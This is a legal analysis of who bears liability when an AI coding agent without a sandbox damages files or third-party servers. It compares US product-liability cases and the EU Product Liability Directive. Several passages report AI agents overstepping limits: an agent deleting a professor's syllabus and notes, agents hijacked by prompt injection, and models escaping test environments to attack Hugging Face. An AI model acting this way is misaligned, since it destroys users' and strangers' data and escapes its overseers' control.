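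Havir sold the press without a guard for the operator's hands. The trade customarily expected buyers to add one, but Bexiga's expert testified that they "almost never" did. The court refused to let a manufacturer leave safety to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser" if it could feasibly install the device itself. It also held that Havir couldn't blame Bexiga for his mistake, because a guard was meant to prevent such mistakes. The court sent the case back for a new trial without finding Havir liable.

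The court distinguished between two kinds of guard. Gates around the ram had to fit each job, so it was impractical for Havir to supply them. A control that required the operator to keep both hands on buttons away from the ram would apparently have worked for every normal job, and the buyer could have disabled it if necessary. By the same reasoning, a court might expect an agent's supplier to confine file changes to the project folder, because that suits most coding tasks, but to let the user choose which servers a project may contact. The supplier could still block all servers until the user chose.

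The expert claimed that buyers "almost never" take the precaution, and a lawsuit over an unsandboxed agent would need similar evidence of how many users set up a sandbox. Prasakis's survey gives the user's side some support, but 38% of its respondents did use a sandbox, which is well above "almost never".

New York courts have been less willing to hold manufacturers liable when the buyer was well informed. In *Biss v. Tenneco, Inc.* (1978), a worker died after a loader without rollover protection went off the road and pinned him against a telephone pole. His employer could have bought a suitable protective structure, made by another company, through the loader's manufacturer. The New York Appellate Division held that the defendants had done enough by telling the buyer about the structure. The danger of a rollover depended on the job and the site, so the buyer was in the best position to weigh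 cost against function.

The New York Court of Appeals turned this idea into a test in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A school bus reversed into Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in the bus company's yard. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm, but the bus company's president had decided against it. Neighbours in the residential area around the yard were already complaining about noise, so he told drivers to sound the horn instead.

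Under Scarangella, a manufacturer is not liable for leaving out an optional safety feature if three conditions hold. The buyer must know the product thoroughly and actually know that the feature is available. The product must have normal uses in which it is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature. The buyer must also be able to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the feature for their intended use.

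The same court returned to the test in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019). Elias Fasolas had rented a small loader with an open cab, and a tree slid into the cab and killed him. The rental company had bought the loader for about $22,000 without an optional door kit that cost $800 to $1,000. A jury awarded $1 million after the trial judge told it to consider whether the loader was safe for "the rental market".

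The New York Court of Appeals ordered a new trial against the manufacturer and distributor. It rejected a rule that would have denied Scarangella's protection to every product sold for rental, because a rental company can know its customers and choose whom it rents to. But the court did not give the manufacturer that protection automatically. In dissent, Judge Rivera argued that the renter was best placed to weigh the risk, and that nothing showed the renter had the necessary information. A hosting company that sets up OpenClaw for its customers would raise the same disagreement, because the company may understand the sandbox well while the customer has never heard of it.

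Sellers can lose on the first condition alone. In the New York Appellate Division's *Mariani v. Guardian Fences of WNY, Inc.* (2021), a truck without a reversing alarm backed over a worker. The employer testified that he "didn't know" the alarm was an option, so the court refused to dismiss the claim of defective design. Mentioning isolation in an agent's documentation may therefore not protect the seller if the user never read it.

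### Developers, companies and everyone else

Scarangella's conditions would probably produce different results for different users of the same agent:

| Condition | Developer | Company with administrators | Non-technical user |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Knows the product well and knows the sandbox exists | Often, but not always | Usually | Rarely |
| The agent has normal uses that are reasonably safe without its own sandbox | Yes, for example inside a virtual machine | Yes, for example on a locked-down test server | Doubtful if the product is meant for ordinary home computers |
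| Can weigh the risks for the intended use | Usually for their own files, less so for other people's | Usually | Rarely |

The supplier's defence is strongest against a company whose security staff compared the options and wrote down why they left the sandbox off. Their choice resembles the bus company president's decision about the alarm. It is harder to say who made the decision if an employee installed the agent without telling the administrators.

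A developer who builds containers at work probably meets all three conditions, but most of the non-users in Prasakis's survey had never considered a sandbox. They may have known that sandboxes existed, which would help the supplier with the first condition. But the court in Scarangella excused the manufacturer because the buyer had made a "well-considered decision", and these non-users apparently never made a decision about sandboxes.

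For non-technical users, the defence would probably fail. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a Claude agent that also deleted a year of the professor's lecture notes. A law professor can understand a warning but may not know how to build a container or what it would protect. A supplier that markets an agent to such people can hardly claim that they were better placed than its own engineers to judge the risk.

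A sandbox also differs from the bus alarm because it may already be part of the program. The bus company would have had to pay for an alarm and live with the noise. An agent's supplier can ship the sandbox switched on and still let the user turn it off, so respect for the buyer's choice is a weaker reason to leave it off. That reason is stronger if the agent has no sandbox, as with Pi. Pi's developers could cite Biss, where another company made the safety equipment and the seller only had to tell the buyer about it.

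A user's informed decision to go without isolation might also defeat the stranger's claim against the supplier. In Scarangella and Biss, the employers rather than the injured workers chose to go without the safety equipment, and that choice still protected the manufacturer. The stranger could answer that an employer has reasons to think about its workers' safety, while someone running an agent has little reason to think about an unknown server owner. Fasolas suggests that a court would consider this difference but need not treat it as decisive.

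### Weighing the cost of a sandbox

Whether an alternative design is reasonable depends largely on its costs and benefits. The Texas Supreme Court requires the injured person to show that the safety benefits were foreseeably greater than the costs, including any loss of usefulness. Suppose that shipping a sandbox costs $4 per user, counting the programming, the support and the time users lose when their tools break. Suppose also that, without a sandbox, each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that causes $10,000 of damage, and that the sandbox would prevent all such accidents. All of these numbers are invented. The expected loss avoided is

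0.001 × $10,000 = $10 per user

The sandbox's net benefit of $6 per user supports calling the agent defective but doesn't prove that it is. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, a design isn't defective just because the proposed alternative is better on balance.

The $10 benefit applies only to users who would otherwise have no isolation. If 38% already use a sandbox, as in Prasakis's survey, the average benefit drops to $6.20 per user. At a fixed cost of $4 per user, shipping a sandbox is worthwhile if more than 40% of users would otherwise be unprotected ($4 ÷ $10). The share of users who follow the advice to set up isolation therefore affects whether the supplier was entitled to rely on that advice.

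Other protections can change the result too. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands. If a reviewing model prevented the same share of losses, only $1.10 of the original $10 would remain, and a $4 sandbox would no longer be worth its cost. Claude Code's supplier could therefore have a better defence than the supplier of an agent with no reviewer. The calculation assumes, however, that the commands the model misses do only average damage. If they cause four times as much damage as the commands it blocks, about a third of the original loss would remain:

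(0.11 × 4) ÷ (0.11 × 4 + 0.89 × 1) = 33%

That is $3.30, still below the $4 cost but close to it.

The test also counts harm to people other than users. Suppose users would bear $3 of the $10 in harm and strangers would bear $7. Users who cared only about their own losses would not pay $4 for the sandbox, so a supplier could truthfully report that customers didn't want it. A court would still compare the $4 with the full $10.

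### Whether an agent counts as a product

These rules apply only if the agent is a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but includes other things when people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Software companies have often argued that they provide a service or information instead.

A US federal court in Florida rejected that argument at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the maker of the chatbot Character.AI for defective design. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the claim because the chatbot was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025 the judge let the claim proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about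 the ideas or expression in its conversations. A missing sandbox fits the first category well, because it concerns what the program can do rather than what it says.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as part of a wider trend because courts had already applied similar reasoning to social media platforms. But the ruling decided only whether the case could continue. The family settled, and the court dismissed the suit in January 2026, according to Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026), so no appeal court reviewed the decision. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes cases in San Francisco that could lead to further rulings.

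### Lost data and lost income

The chatbot cases concern deaths, which product liability law clearly covers, while the scenario involves data. The Restatement covers damage to property other than the defective product, but generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law. If the agent had made the computer overheat and burn, the owner would have a conventional property damage claim. It is much less certain that deleted files are property in this sense.

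Customers alleged that version 5.0 of America Online's program had damaged the software and data on their computers, and the company asked its insurer to pay for its defence. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the policy, which covered physical damage to tangible property, did not cover harm to data and software. The case interpreted an insurance contract and doesn't settle what product liability law covers, but a supplier of agents could use the same reasoning.

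The stranger faces the same problem, since the server's hardware still works. The cost of restoring the data may count as property damage, but a court is more likely to treat income lost during the outage as purely financial, unless it accepts that the lost data was property. This may be a bigger obstacle than whether software is a product, because most of the damage coding agents do is to data.

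### Licences, terms and free software

The user has usually accepted terms that favour the supplier. Pi and OpenClaw use the MIT licence, which provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability for damages. Codex and Gemini CLI use the Apache licence, which makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work" and makes them assume the risks of using their rights under the licence.

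Paid services have similar limits. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms capped the company's total liability at $100 or whatever the customer had paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's used the same $100 figure but counted only six months of payments. Someone who had paid OpenAI $20 a month for a year could recover at most

12 × $20 = $240

even if the lost files were worth $10,000.

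The Restatement doesn't allow such terms to defeat a claim for personal injury from a new product. That rule doesn't cover property damage, so a court may well enforce the terms against the user who lost files, depending on the state, how clearly the supplier presented them, and whether the customer is a consumer. The terms can't bind the stranger, who never agreed to them.

Free software creates a separate obstacle because strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products commercially. A company that gives away an agent to promote paid access to its model would probably count as a commercial distributor, but a volunteer who publishes an agent on GitHub probably would not. An injured person could still sue the volunteer for negligence, but would have to show that the volunteer owed them a duty of care, and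 the volunteer may be unable to pay a judgment.

### The user's own share of the blame

In most states, a jury can reduce the award if the injured person was partly at fault. A user who had read the advice, knew how to use a container and skipped it to save time might lose a large part of the claim. The user could cite Bexiga to argue that the mistake shouldn't count because the missing protection was meant to guard against it. That argument is weaker for an expert who made a deliberate choice than for a teenager using the machine for the first time.

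The stranger did nothing wrong and can sue the user for negligence. A court would then ask whether a reasonably careful person would have isolated the agent. The user could cite Prasakis's survey as evidence that many people don't. That evidence would be relevant but would not decide the case, just as manufacturers' custom of leaving out guards did not decide Bexiga.

Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable. They can still dispute whether they were careless, whether their conduct caused the harm and how much others were at fault.

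The cases about models that escaped from test environments are closer to the stranger's half of the scenario. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public-interest nonprofit sued to hold OpenAI liable for the attack on Hugging Face. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed with three other groups in November 2026, accused Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking California's unfair competition law. The complaint asks for court orders, not compensation, so the owner of a damaged server would not get paid even if the groups win. These suits won't show how a court would divide blame between an AI company and a user who skipped isolation, because the companies or their contractors were running the agents in the Hugging Face attack and the other test escapes.

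### Proposed US laws

Congress has considered both expanding and narrowing developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. It would classify those systems as products and restrict the use of contract terms to limit developers' liability. If Congress passed it in that form, the question the Garcia settlement left open would matter much less, but the user would still have to prove that a reasonable sandbox was available.

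Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products with clients. Developers would have to publish technical information about their systems to qualify. Much like Scarangella, the bill would shift responsibility to a knowledgeable user who has been told about the product's limits. It would do little in the coding scenario unless the definition of a professional covered the person running the agent. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

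State product liability law still applies. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state rules on AI, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) argues that the order doesn't free companies from lawsuits over how they design their systems.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled several of these questions by legislation. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, whether people install it or use it online. A manufacturer can be liable without having been careless, and contract terms can't exclude or limit that liability to the injured person.

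Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which the directive's introductory text extends to some kinds of misuse, such as mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. The introductory text also states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Both points help a user who skipped the container. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the user would need more than a comparison with Codex.

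The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, although the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include data on how many customers use the sandbox. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement for secure defaults could count as such a rule once it applies.

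If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because it is technically complex, the person may only have to show that a defect or its role in the damage was likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In the scenario, proving the cause might be fairly easy if the agent kept a record of its commands. It would be harder to prove that people were entitled to expect a sandbox, since so many agents ship without one.

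The directive's main limitation is the kind of damage it covers. Only individuals can claim, and it excludes data that people use for work, even if they also use it privately:

| Loss in the scenario | Covered? |
| :- | :- |
| Family photographs on the user's computer | Yes |
| A program the user was writing for an employer | No |
| Data on a private hobby server | Yes |
| Data on a company's server | No |
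| Income the company lost during the outage | No |

The directive therefore helps people who use agents at home the most, and they are also the least likely to know how to set up a container. It offers very little help to professional developers who lose their work, although they are among the main users of coding agents.

A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The directive's introductory text gives the example of someone who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A manufacturer could argue that skipping a recommended container is similar. That argument is stronger for a sandbox that takes one click to turn on than for a container that requires a build file and several commands.

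The fault of a third party doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If the agent was defective because it was too easy to hijack, its manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker who planted the prompt injection. When the loss falls on the owner of a hobby server, the user is also a third party, so the owner could recover the full loss from the manufacturer even though the user had ignored the advice. The manufacturer could then try to recover some of it from the user under national law.

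The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes an agent without a sandbox is not liable under it. Supplying software counts as commercial if it is done in exchange for payment, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds a volunteer's agent into its own product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the agent.

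EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026. They generally can't make the rules stricter or more lenient, though they have some choice over whether manufacturers can escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. National law also determines how courts assess a user's fault. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company. The court would have to apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible.

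Companies whose servers an agent damages have to rely on national negligence or contract law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI systems, including claims against their users. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a company suing a user who never switched on isolation will have to prove its case without that help.
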